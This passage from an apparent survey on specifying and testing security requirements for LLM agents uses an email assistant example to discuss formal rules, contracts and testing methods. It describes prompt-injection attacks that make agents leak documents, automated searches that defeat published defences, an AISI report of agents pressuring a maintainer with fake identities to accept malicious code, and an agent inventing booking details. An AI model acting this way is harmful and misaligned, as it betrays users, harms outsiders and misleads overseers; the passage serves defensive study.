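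Complete test coverage would not reveal that the assistant gives away the contract. Two tests, one with a permitted recipient and one with a stranger, execute both branches of the repaired `send_mail` function. Such tests often replace the model with a stub that returns a prepared tool call, so the model never runs. Even with the real model, much the same lines of code compute its output for any email, so one harmless message covers nearly all of them.

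The branches of a conventional program also help testers decide which inputs they can treat alike. If a purchasing program handles all orders below £500 on the same path, testers can try a few small orders and expect the rest to behave the same way. The model's code has no branch that separates emails whose instructions it will follow from other emails, so testers have no such reason to expect the result for one email to hold for another. Xiong and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the harness, where tests covered decisions with a fixed format or a limited set of values better than those that depend on open-ended text.

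*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a more relevant measure, which estimates how well a set of tests addresses the requirements in a prompt. It uses a model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each token affects the processing of the others. Tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. However, the measure is meant for checking code that a model has generated from a task description. Developers have that description from the start, but they don't have the supplier's next email when they write the tests.

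### Changes of model

The firm's evidence can also stop being valid even if no one changes the code. If a settings file names the model version, an upgrade appears in code review as one changed line. If it names only a service, the provider can replace the model behind that service without any change to the repository. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that providers do this without changing the address the software calls, and that they rarely disclose which behaviours have got worse.

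Behaviour can change abruptly between model versions. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models keep doctests, which are usage examples that double as tests, when writing Python code. Anthropic's Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. Average scores might not reveal such a change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared models before and after five updates within the same family. Average accuracy could rise while answers to individual questions got worse, and no single signal from the models predicted which answers would get worse.

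Updates can also repair behavioural flaws. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In an independent study, Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce all the closed prompt-injection vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw assistant on two newer models and succeeded with only six. They attribute the failed attempts to the models' safety training. Whether a weakness in a harness can be exploited therefore depends partly on the model attached to it.

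*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model version where the provider allows it and repeating the evaluation after every update. Pinning the version may not be enough. *Silent Updates* (2026) counts undisclosed changes to safety filters, or to the rules for routing requests between models, as updates even when the model's weights stay the same.

### What a trusted model can guarantee

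MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 lists three ways to detect the weakness, and static analysis is not among them. Two are forms of dynamic analysis, in which testers run known attacks adapted to the system, and either people or programs interpret the results. The third is a design review, which MITRE says works best together with dynamic analysis. MITRE also advises testers to run each test case several times, and to test again whenever the developer adopts a new model or the weights change. MITRE says the repetition is meant to ensure that troublesome behaviour "is not possible", but no number of passing runs can establish that.

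If only the prompt forbids sending documents, the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a protection in ordinary processors. A program can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor will then not execute anything stored there. By contrast, training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that they call "inherently conditional and statistical", meaning that it holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the context.

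Suppose a firm measures that its email assistant leaks a document in response to one in every thousand ordinary supplier emails. That rate applies only to ordinary emails, and an attacker will look for wording that works far more often. If some wording succeeds only 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Processors also fail occasionally, but a supplier cannot normally raise their failure rate by changing the wording of an email.

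Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that nobody can formally prove that an LLM will always enforce a policy. They add that attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but make the model break the policy, because it represents text internally as continuous quantities. They consider a provable defence built on an LLM "challenging—perhaps impossible", and recommend correcting the model's decisions with deterministic information from outside it.

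### Is conventional software any different?

A sceptic could answer that software engineers have faced these problems for decades. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. Conventional programs also have unwritten requirements and timing faults that appear in one run out of thousands, and they depend on libraries that change.

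Static analysis is useful despite undecidability because an analyser can approximate. A sound taint analysis may report paths that can never occur, but it misses no real one. The approximation has to be tight enough for people to work with the results, and for ordinary code it often is. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) had an LLM write summaries of how data passes through called methods, and a checker then proved the summaries sound. Without summaries, the taint analysis exceeded its 30-minute limit on three of six applications. With them, the slowest application took less than three minutes, including the check, and the researchers saw no additional false alarms.

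The sceptic's comparison fails on data flow. The obvious sound summary of a model call is that the output depends on the whole input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this rule while an agent runs, and describes it as sound but possibly "overly conservative". A narrower summary made before the run has to be based on observed outputs, as PRISM's labels are, and the model may behave differently on the next input.

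Ordinary software can have unwritten requirements too. A reviewer of a payroll program may not know the firm's overtime policy, but the programmer had to choose some rule to write the code, and the reviewer can read and question it. Whether the model includes the contract in its answer is determined only during the run, so a reviewer has no such decision to read beforehand. The comparison with library updates is fair up to a point. The firm can usually get the old and new versions of a library and compare their code. It usually cannot get the weights of a hosted model, and a list of changed numbers would not show what happens to the contract.

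### Can LLM reviewers close the gap?

An LLM can read the prompt, the tool descriptions and the harness together, which no taint rule does. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review redundant. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. He also claims that people who review machine-written code tend to approve whatever looks plausible. The paper synthesises earlier work and contains no new experiment. It concerns code in general, but its argument extends naturally to the review of LLM agents. An LLM reviewing the email assistant might notice that a stranger's mail enters the same prompt as the manager's request, and that the rule on documents is unclear about supporting attachments.

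LLM reviewers still miss many flaws in code. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, two Airbnb engineers tested three models on flaws that the company had found and fixed in its own software. The best model found 57% of the flaws when reviewing the code changes that introduced them, and the best result when searching the whole repository was 69%. The tests had only 40 and 49 cases, so the true rates could plausibly be about 15 points lower or higher. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) concludes that LLMs can infer a programmer's intentions where traditional tools often cannot, but that they are far from mature enough to rely on. Neither result shows how well an LLM would predict a behavioural flaw. The Airbnb engineers included only problems fixed by changing application code, so their data would omit a behavioural tendency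 that was fixed by switching to a new model.

Monperrus identifies several weaknesses in code review by LLMs. An LLM may silently approve a change it is unsure about, whereas a human reviewer would usually admit the doubt. A model reviewing code written by a model from the same family may share the blind spots that produced the fault. An attacker can also hide instructions in a code comment to make the reviewing agent overlook a vulnerability, and he acknowledges that no defence fully solves this. He suggests using several independent reviewers, training them to abstain when uncertain, and using models specialised in security. He also keeps human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements "that no agent has been given access to".

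The last of his exceptions covers the over-helpful attachment, because the manager never wrote down that a yes or no would be enough. In arguing for agents, he also claims that their reviews are deterministic. That is doubtful for hosted models as they are normally run, and *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that LLM judges' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the context.

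An LLM reviewing the email assistant would be most useful for the design review that MITRE recommends. It could list doubtful rules and risky combinations of tools, with a test email for each. But it would still be predicting another model's behaviour from a description of the system. Somebody would have to run the assistant on those emails to find out whether it attaches the contract in one run out of fifty or in none.

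## How can a security requirement on behaviour be stated precisely?

The purchasing firm might begin with the rule "do not leak confidential files". Two people reading the log of the same run could disagree about whether the email assistant broke this rule. They might differ on whether the haulage contract is confidential, whether typing its rates into a reply counts as leaking a file, and whether the manager's request covered the disclosure. A precise requirement settles these questions in advance, so any person or program examining a trajectory reaches the same verdict. The main proposals for agents date from late 2025 and 2026, and all are preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

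### Rules on trajectories

A trajectory rule states which sequences of tool calls are acceptable. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff. A shop's written policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. The paper turns this into a rule for the tool that reads an order. Before calling the tool, the agent must have successfully looked up the customer by email address, the order must exist, and it must belong to that customer.

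The formal rule requires that the order belong to the person identified, a condition the written sentence lacks. It also covers only one tool and does not accept a name and zip code, so fully translating the sentence would take several such rules.

The email assistant's rule on documents can be written in past-time temporal logic, a notation for statements about what has happened so far in a run. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that checks tool calls against rules in this style. It has three operators. "Previous" refers to the event just before, "once" is true if something happened at any earlier point, and "since" is true if a condition has held without a break from some earlier event until now. With "since", the rule is:

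```
always:   send(d, r) and outsider(r)
          implies   (not withdrawn(d, r)) since asked(d, r)
```

Here `d` is a company document and `r` is a recipient. `send(d, r)` is true when the assistant calls the mail tool with `d` attached and `r` as the recipient. `asked(d, r)` is true when the manager asks for `d` to go to `r`, and `withdrawn(d, r)` is true when the manager cancels that request. The assistant may send a document to an outsider only if the manager has asked for it to go to that person and has not cancelled the request.

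When the assistant attaches the haulage contract to its reply about 14 May, `send` and `outsider` are true but `asked` has never been true, so the run breaks the rule. This holds whether the model followed a planted sentence or was over-helpful, so nobody has to work out why it attached the contract.

The implementer must compute `asked` from data that outsiders cannot write. Sankar and colleagues take their facts from the shop's database and a record of earlier events. They don't count text in a tool's output as evidence, so an email claiming that the manager has already approved the attachment would change nothing. Their system refuses the call if a fact is missing or malformed.

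The rule covers attachments only, so the assistant could still type the haulage rates into its reply. A small state machine would prevent this. The assistant starts in a state called "clear", and opening a confidential file moves it to "exposed", where it stays for the rest of the task. In that state it may not write to any outsider, whatever the message contains. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similar idea, in which an agent's whole context takes on the confidentiality label of any protected record the agent reads.

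This stricter rule would also block the correct answer, because the assistant has to open the contract to find the collection days before it can tell the supplier that 14 May is fine. The firm could move the collection days to a separate file, or have each outgoing message checked instead of banning them all. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* does the latter by checking the destination and, when needed, the content.

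### Behavioural contracts

An assistant that never sends anything satisfies both of these rules, so a behavioural contract also states what counts as doing the job. The idea comes from Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's method for ordinary programs. A programmer using it states what must be true before a routine runs, what will be true afterwards and what must stay true throughout. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts this method to agents with a five-part contract, (C, I, A, V, G).

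| Part | What it contains | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| C: context and preconditions | The caller's authority, the state of the session and the sources of evidence the task requires | The manager is logged in, and the assistant can read the supplier's message and the delivery arrangements |
| I: input domain | The requests or events that the contract covers | Requests to answer a message from outside the firm |
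| A: acceptable outcomes | A class of good results, any of which will do | A reply that answers the question, or a note to the manager that the files do not give the date |
| V: verdict | A procedure that grades the trajectory as pass, fail or indeterminate | Code checks recipients and attachments, and a model grades whether the reply answers the question |
| G: operating envelope | Limits on time, cost and tool calls, plus absolute security prohibitions | At most 20 tool calls, and no company document to an outsider unless the manager asked for it |

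A trajectory satisfies the contract if the preconditions hold, the code checks and the graded part both pass, and the run stays within the envelope. For safety rules, an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure. A is a class of outcomes, so "14 May is fine" and "Yes, we can take delivery that day" both pass, whereas a conventional test might accept only one exact wording.

Song also requires a contract to distinguish missing evidence from a negative finding. If the assistant tries to look up whether a file is confidential and the server does not respond, the assistant must not conclude that the file is harmless. It has to hold back or refer the decision to a person, and say what evidence is missing.

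There is little evidence for the method. One of Song's two case studies is an ordinary program with no LLM, and the other uses numbers made up for illustration. The paper explains how to write a contract but does not show that agents with contracts behave better.

Song's contract gives a verdict on one trajectory, but an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, define what it means for such an agent to satisfy a contract. They divide the constraints into hard and soft ones. At each step *t*, C_hard(*t*) is the share of hard constraints that hold, and C_soft(*t*) is the share of soft constraints that hold. An agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies a contract over a session if, given that the preconditions hold at the start:

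- with probability at least *p*, C_hard(*t*) = 1 at every step; and
- with probability at least *p*, whenever C_soft(*t*) falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within *k* steps and before the session ends.

Suppose the email assistant has four soft constraints on its drafts: a greeting, the manager's signature, fewer than 150 words, and the supplier's language. The firm chooses *p* = 0.95, δ = 0.25 and *k* = 2. A draft that lacks both the greeting and the signature scores 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.75. Adding either one within two steps raises the score to the threshold. In at least 95% of sessions, the assistant must recover from every such lapse. This kind of requirement suits tone and format, because a lapse does no lasting harm once the draft is corrected.

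The definition doesn't suit disclosure. Suppose the firm adds "send no confidential document to an outsider" as a fifth soft constraint. If the assistant sends the supplier the haulage contract but meets the other four constraints, it scores 0.8. That is still above the 0.75 threshold, so the disclosure doesn't count as a lapse. Lowering δ to 0.1 would put the score below the threshold. But Bhardwaj and colleagues score each step independently of earlier steps, so if the assistant next files the supplier's message without breaking a rule, its score returns to 1. It has then formally recovered within one step, even though the supplier still has the firm's transport rates.

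Disclosure therefore belongs among the hard constraints, where a single violation breaches the contract. Even there, with *p* = 0.95, the assistant could disclose a document in one session out of twenty and still satisfy the definition. At 200 sessions a day, *p* = 0.999 would allow one such session every five days on average. The firm could require *p* = 1, but testing alone could never confirm that the assistant meets that requirement.

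### Noninterference and relative security

Trajectory rules and contracts both require someone to decide what the assistant may release, but noninterference, a classical requirement from information-flow theory, does not. It holds if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to a given observer.

Noninterference is too strict for the email assistant. Suppose the supplier is the observer and the firm's files are the secret. If the supplier asks whether the haulage company collects on 14 May, a useful assistant's answer depends on what the files say, which noninterference forbids. The usual remedy is declassification, in which a release policy lists the permitted disclosures, but someone has to write that policy for each task.

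*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same checks on its tool calls, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. Whatever the reference agent discloses while doing the task counts as permitted. The idea comes from work on attacks such as Spectre, which exploit processors that run instructions ahead of time.

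Dongol defines a leak as a pair of runs with these properties:

```
secrets(run1) = s1        secrets(run2) = s2
attacker_actions(run1) = attacker_actions(run2)
observations(run1) ≠ observations(run2)
```

The attacker did the same thing in both runs and saw different results, so they can tell s1 from s2. An agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference also has a leak between the same two secrets, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. To cause the leak in the reference, the attacker may send a different message from the one they sent the agent.

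Suppose two versions of the haulage contract have the same collection days but different prices. The supplier's planted sentence makes the assistant attach the contract, so the supplier can tell the versions apart. The reference assistant only answers questions about dates, and no email can make it reveal a price. The assistant fails the requirement because it leaks information that the reference assistant does not.

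Dongol treats an agent as relatively secure in some cases where the model obeys an attacker. In one, a user authorises an agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent complies. This exceeds the agent's authorisation, but the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine meeting request, so the agent is relatively secure against this attack. It would not be relatively secure if it sent the attacker a password reset code, because the reference never sends one.

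### Approving a tool or approving one exact call

Many agents ask the user for approval before they act, and Dongol uses relative security to compare two ways of asking. In both, an agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that the user has approved, and sends it. The agent also holds private data in its memory that the task never requires it to send.

In the tool version, an approval lets the agent use the send tool once, with any content. The attacker's email contains an instruction to send the private data. The model follows this instruction after the user has approved her reply but before the agent sends it. The agent sends the private data, which uses up the approval, so the system then blocks the user's reply. The reference never sends the private data, so the agent is not relatively secure.

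In the exact-call version, the user approves one specific message. The system blocks the injected call unless the private data is identical to the approved reply. In either case, an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages receives the approved reply and learns nothing more. Dongol proves this for every attack that consists of send instructions, provided the model eventually stops following them.

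An attacker who can also observe timing can still learn a little. If the private data matches the approved reply, the injected call sends it one step early, so the attacker can infer that the two are the same. For the email assistant, this is a far smaller risk than losing the haulage contract. The manager should therefore approve "send this text to this supplier with no attachment" rather than "allow the assistant to send an email".

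Two other systems follow the same principle. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact proposal and let the agent use it only once. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), software outside the agent writes the confirmation message, and any change to the action requires a new approval. The user also has to see the action's real details, which Claude Code's approval prompt did not show in the symbolic-link attack.

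### What relative security leaves out

Relative security concerns what an attacker can learn, regardless of how. In another of Dongol's cases, an agent holds a secret report. Its task is to post the report on a public status page if an outsider's email contains the number 0, and to do nothing if the email contains 1. An attacker sends 1 with the instruction "send me the report", and the agent emails it to them. The agent still satisfies relative security, because the attacker could have sent 0 and read the same report on the page.

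This is reasonable if the firm cares only about secrecy. If it also needs a record of everyone who received the report, or wants outgoing mail to follow its rules, it needs a trajectory rule as well. The definition can also produce odd results when permissions change. For example, if the task involves emailing a secret to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret again through a web request, the agent counts as secure because the reference also reveals it. If the firm then withdraws permission to send mail, the reference no longer reveals the secret, and the same web request counts as a leak.

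The definition also does not account for how much the attacker learns from a single message. Suppose the reference assistant answers one question about one date, and an injection makes the real assistant send the full list of collection days. For any two different lists, some date appears on only one, and asking about that date would distinguish them. The reference therefore has a matching leak for every pair of lists, so the full disclosure passes. Under Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, the reference's input may not depend on the secrets, and the full disclosure would fail.

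Relative security does not apply to the email assistant as described so far, because it requires a trusted planner to fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and the assistant's model chooses each call as it goes. The firm would have to rebuild the assistant to use the definition. Even then, the definition would not catch the over-helpful attachment if the plan included attaching the contract, because the reference would attach it too. It also does not cover injections that cause harm without revealing anything, such as one that deletes mail.

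Dongol's proofs cover 25 small example agents. He wrote the proofs with help from Claude Code and checked every one in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This check is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions describe a real agent.

### Who decides what an ambiguous request allows?

The formal rule on attachments depends on `asked`, and someone has to decide whether "answer the supplier's question about delivery" made it true. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if the request and its context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions, so the same request can be underspecified in one office but not in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the example "Handle my travel",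 which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. It recommends translating such requests into named resources, permitted operations and limits that a machine can enforce.

An outsider's text can sometimes properly supply a detail missing from the user's request. *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, distinguishes this from expanding the task. An agent may take the location of a calendar event from a booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address, following it would be a new disclosure that the user never authorised. Similarly, "do what Ella tells you" does not authorise a new transfer to Ella's account, but permission to pay her up to a stated amount does.

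By this standard, the assistant may use the supplier's email to decide which date to check but not which documents to send. A drawback is that the assistant would also need the manager's consent to act on an innocent request to copy in the supplier's warehouse.

It also doesn't help with the over-helpful attachment, because the manager's own words are ambiguous. The firm can decide in advance what the agent should do in such cases. Song makes a business owner responsible for approving the intended behaviour, while an engineer helps specify the evidence the agent needs and maintains the tests. The owner could decide, for example, that supporting documents stay inside the firm unless the manager names them. The owner can also set limits that the manager cannot override, such as a ban on sending board papers to outsiders.

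Otherwise the assistant can ask the user. Song distinguishes asking the user to clarify a request from holding back for lack of evidence and from referring a risky decision to an accountable person. A user who answers a clarifying question has not necessarily given permission to act. In an example from *Authorization Closure Graph*, a customer explains why they want to cancel an order. The explanation gives the agent a fact it needed, but the customer still has to confirm the cancellation.

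An assistant that asked too many questions would be tiresome, and the manager might start approving messages without reading them. When a disclosure can't be undone, it is still better for the assistant to disclose little by default and then ask, because the firm cannot take back a contract it has sent.

If neither the firm nor the manager decides how to read an instruction, the model's actions settle it. Researchers face the same choice when they build tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) is a benchmark that checks whether agents exceed their authority. Each task comes with a clarified intention and a list of unauthorised actions, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions based on these. A score therefore measures agreement with one reading of each instruction, which a particular firm's managers may not share.

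### What happens when the requirement is wrong?

Tests, proofs and runtime checks all compare the agent with the stated requirement, so a mistake in the requirement affects all their results. If the firm adopts only the rule on attachments, the assistant could still type the haulage rates into its replies, even after a thousand clean test runs or a proof that the harness blocks every forbidden attachment. Song acknowledges that an agent can pass every test and still fail in a way the contract omitted.

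A rule from Kamath and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formal condition accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the condition does not check that the card belongs to the customer. Unless another rule or the shop's software checks this, a system that enforced the condition perfectly would allow a refund to a stranger's card. Sankar and colleagues illustrate their system with a similar attack, in which a planted instruction charges a price difference to the attacker's gift card. Their rules stop it because the card is not on the customer's account.

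Sankar and colleagues also estimate the gap between a written policy and its formal version. Their 45 rules for shops, airlines and telecom companies, drafted by an AI system and corrected by hand, cover only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The system blocked every forbidden call the agents attempted. An LLM judge that compared the runs with the full written policies still flagged 5.6% of runs, down from 9.7% without the rules. The judge makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate.

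Two of the rules were also stricter than the written policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls that the system blocked broke only those two. Counting every blocked call as a prevented violation would therefore overstate how often the agents tried to violate the policy.

The firm can look for such mistakes before it relies on test results. Song recommends that at least two experts independently label a sample of real cases, since persistent disagreement usually means a rule is ambiguous. The firm could show two managers the run in which the assistant confirms 14 May and attaches the haulage contract. If one calls it a leak and the other calls it good service, the rule needs to be clarified before the firm tests the assistant against it.

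## How are behavioural flaws found by testing?

Behavioural testing means running the agent on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Suppose the purchasing firm has a rule that supporting documents stay inside the firm unless the manager names them. It can run the email assistant in a mock mailbox, where mistakes do no harm, and check whether the assistant follows the rule. The firm has to choose the inputs and needs a test oracle, which is the rule or judge that determines whether a run passed. Some tests use only ordinary requests, while others include text from a simulated attacker.

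### Ordinary tasks with confidential data within reach

The simplest test gives the agent a realistic task and puts confidential material where the agent will find it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve such tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. In one, a customer asks about a delayed laptop order. The agent can read the order, the delivery records and the firm's correspondence with its supplier. It may update the customer but must not reveal who the supplier is or what it charges. Another LLM plays the customer, with instructions to be pushy and ask for both.

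The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent can avoid leaking data by doing nothing. Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on every scenario. In Singapore's runs of the laptop task, two models met every correctness criterion in all ten runs but broke at least one safety criterion in each. The third broke no safety criterion and was fully correct in eight runs. Across the exercise, between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of scenarios and the institute.

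Some of that range comes from the test environment. The institutes shared scenarios, models and criteria, but each built its own harness and tools. On the six scenarios designed in Singapore, the safest model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. The purchasing firm's assistant will therefore probably behave somewhat differently in the real mailbox than in the mock one.

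An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. When a booking website failed to open, one agent reasoned that it was in a test environment, invented the reservation details and entered the flights in the calendar. The simulated user can distort results too. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the LLM playing the user began to behave like an assistant. Realistic changes in the user's manner can also affect results. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues) found that performance can drop sharply when the user is more impatient, incoherent or sceptical.

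### TAI3 and the search for a wording that fails

A dozen hand-written scenarios cover few of the ways a manager might phrase a request. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), published at NeurIPS as *TAI3*, describes a method that generates requests systematically and then searches for wordings that cause the agent to make errors. All the requests are harmless, and an error is any action that departs from what the user meant.

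TAI3 starts from the parameters of the agent's tools, such as the start time in a smart lock's function for admitting guests. For each parameter, an LLM lists the kinds of value a user might ask for and sorts them into valid, invalid and underspecified. The agent should carry out valid requests, refuse or question invalid ones, and ask for the missing detail in underspecified ones. The smart lock, for example, cannot grant weekly recurring access. When a user asked for this, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini gave the guest permanent access.

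Each kind of value for each parameter forms one cell in a table, much as conventional testers group inputs that a program should treat alike. A model may treat two wordings of the same request differently, so TAI3 also searches within each cell:

1. An LLM writes a simple request for the cell, called the seed task, for which the intended result is known.
2. An LLM rewords the seed, borrowing from up to three strategies that caused errors in earlier tests. It then checks each new version and discards any that changes the user's intent.
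3. A small language model ranks the remaining versions by how likely they are to cause an error.
4. The agent runs the five highest-ranked versions, and TAI3 compares its actions with the intended result. If a rewording causes an error in a new way, TAI3 stores the strategy for later use.

For the ranking, TAI3 measures how easily the small model could have worked out the intended action from the reworded request:

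```
score(u') = Σ_i  log P( I_i | u', I_1 ... I_(i-1) )
```

Here `u'` is the reworded request and `I_i` is the *i*-th token of the intended action. A low score means that the small model assigns the intended action a low probability, so the request is probably easy to misread. The ranking saves time because a small model can be queried quickly, whereas an agent can take many seconds over each action.

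For the email assistant, one cell would be a reply with no attachment. The seed task could be "Tell the supplier whether we can take the delivery on 14 May, and don't attach anything." A rewording might be "The supplier is asking about the 14th. It's all in the haulage contract, so go through that and get back to them. They only need a yes or no." The intent is the same, but the rewording mentions the contract just before the instruction to reply. The small model would probably assign a lower probability to an empty attachment list here, so the rewording would rank higher. If the assistant then attaches the contract, the `attachments` parameter has the wrong value and TAI3 records an error.

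Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tool functions from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work, including Gmail. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers knew of no earlier method for this task, so they built a simple baseline. In it, an LLM rewords the request, reflects on why the agent was not confused, and tries again. Both methods could run the agent up to five times per cell. The table shows the share of cells in which each version found at least one error.

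| Version | Valid requests | Invalid requests | Underspecified requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.6% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Baseline with ranking | 60.8% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| Baseline with stored strategies | 58.3% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Full TAI3 | 63.5% | 62.4% | 64.3% |

The improvement over the baseline is modest, and even simple rewording exposed errors in more than half the cells. A cell counts if any of five deliberately awkward wordings causes an error, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. With only five runs per cell, some errors may also be due to sampling and might have appeared with the seed task too. The models are now old. The method also found errors in stronger models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the open-weight models tested failed more often.

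The table of cells is useful even without the search, because it shows what a test set leaves out. For a function that sends email, TAI3 lists 35 cells. The 60 test cases for that function in Agent-SafetyBench, an existing benchmark, cover only four of them.

The researchers also tried some of the reworded requests by hand on Proxy AI, a commercial email assistant. When asked to reply to Sarah with the financial projections she had requested, it instead wrote a new email and sent the confidential figures to an address it had made up. The recipient check in the purchasing firm's harness would have refused that address. The full method requires access to the agent's tool calls, which some commercial products hide.

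### Unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's cyber evaluations

Tests sometimes reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. In 122 cyber runs, for example, UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Its *Incident Report* says the institute was using seven models to compare two simulated networks. Nobody had planted hostile instructions, and the agents took the unsanctioned actions to solve their assigned task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

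UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour in public products. It tests under these conditions to measure the most a model can do. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. The mistake does not fully explain this behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

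The runs show that, under these conditions, a model can take sustained and deceptive action against outsiders without being asked to. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

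Internet access was on and classifiers were off in every run, so the results can't show how much either condition contributed. UK AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

The purchasing firm can still base a test on this by giving the assistant tasks that it cannot complete within its rules, such as answering a supplier's question when the answer is not in the purchasing folder. The assistant should tell the manager that it cannot find the answer. If it instead searches other folders or writes to a stranger for help, the firm has found a flaw that tests with solvable tasks would probably miss.

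### Fixed sets of attacks

In adversarial testing, the tester acts as the supplier who plants an instruction in an email. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal for a stated set of attacks and number of tries.

The approach that takes the least compute uses a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants instructions in the data that its tools return. The user's task and the attacker's goal vary from test to test, but the wording of the attack usually comes from a ready-made set. Code then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved in the simulated environment. Each test takes about as much compute as one run of the agent, and other teams can repeat it exactly.

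Defences often do very well on such tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences on AgentDojo that change the prompt. One marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injection, and its developers had reported a rate of 2%.

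Such a result shows only that the agent resists those particular attacks. A developer may have trained the model on similar ones, and a real attacker can write different ones. Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated, because wordings that worked on 2024 models may fail on later models that are still vulnerable to new wordings. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that most of OpenClaw's old prompt injections failed on newer models, because those researchers replayed known attacks.

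### Automated search for attacks that work

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues automated this with a program that repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the agent, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better attacks. In one version, an LLM writes the attacks and learns from a reward whenever they come closer to the goal. In another, the program keeps the best attacks so far and has an LLM vary them.

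When the researchers ran this kind of search on AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95% against both prompt-based defences, and from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign. They also tested four filters for detecting injected text. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers broke twelve defences in all, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero.

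These numbers do not predict how many of a supplier's emails would succeed. The researchers gave the search ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, whatever the effort. When attacking the filters, the search also had access to each filter's confidence score that a text was hostile, which a supplier normally would not have. Information about how a defence worked also raised the success rate, from 76% to 95% against one called MELON.

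Automated search can take a lot of computation. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a text of only 20 tokens. Automated search can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, it succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a human competition together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with more than 500 people, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better, but a failed search is still weak evidence of safety.

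### Human red-teaming competitions

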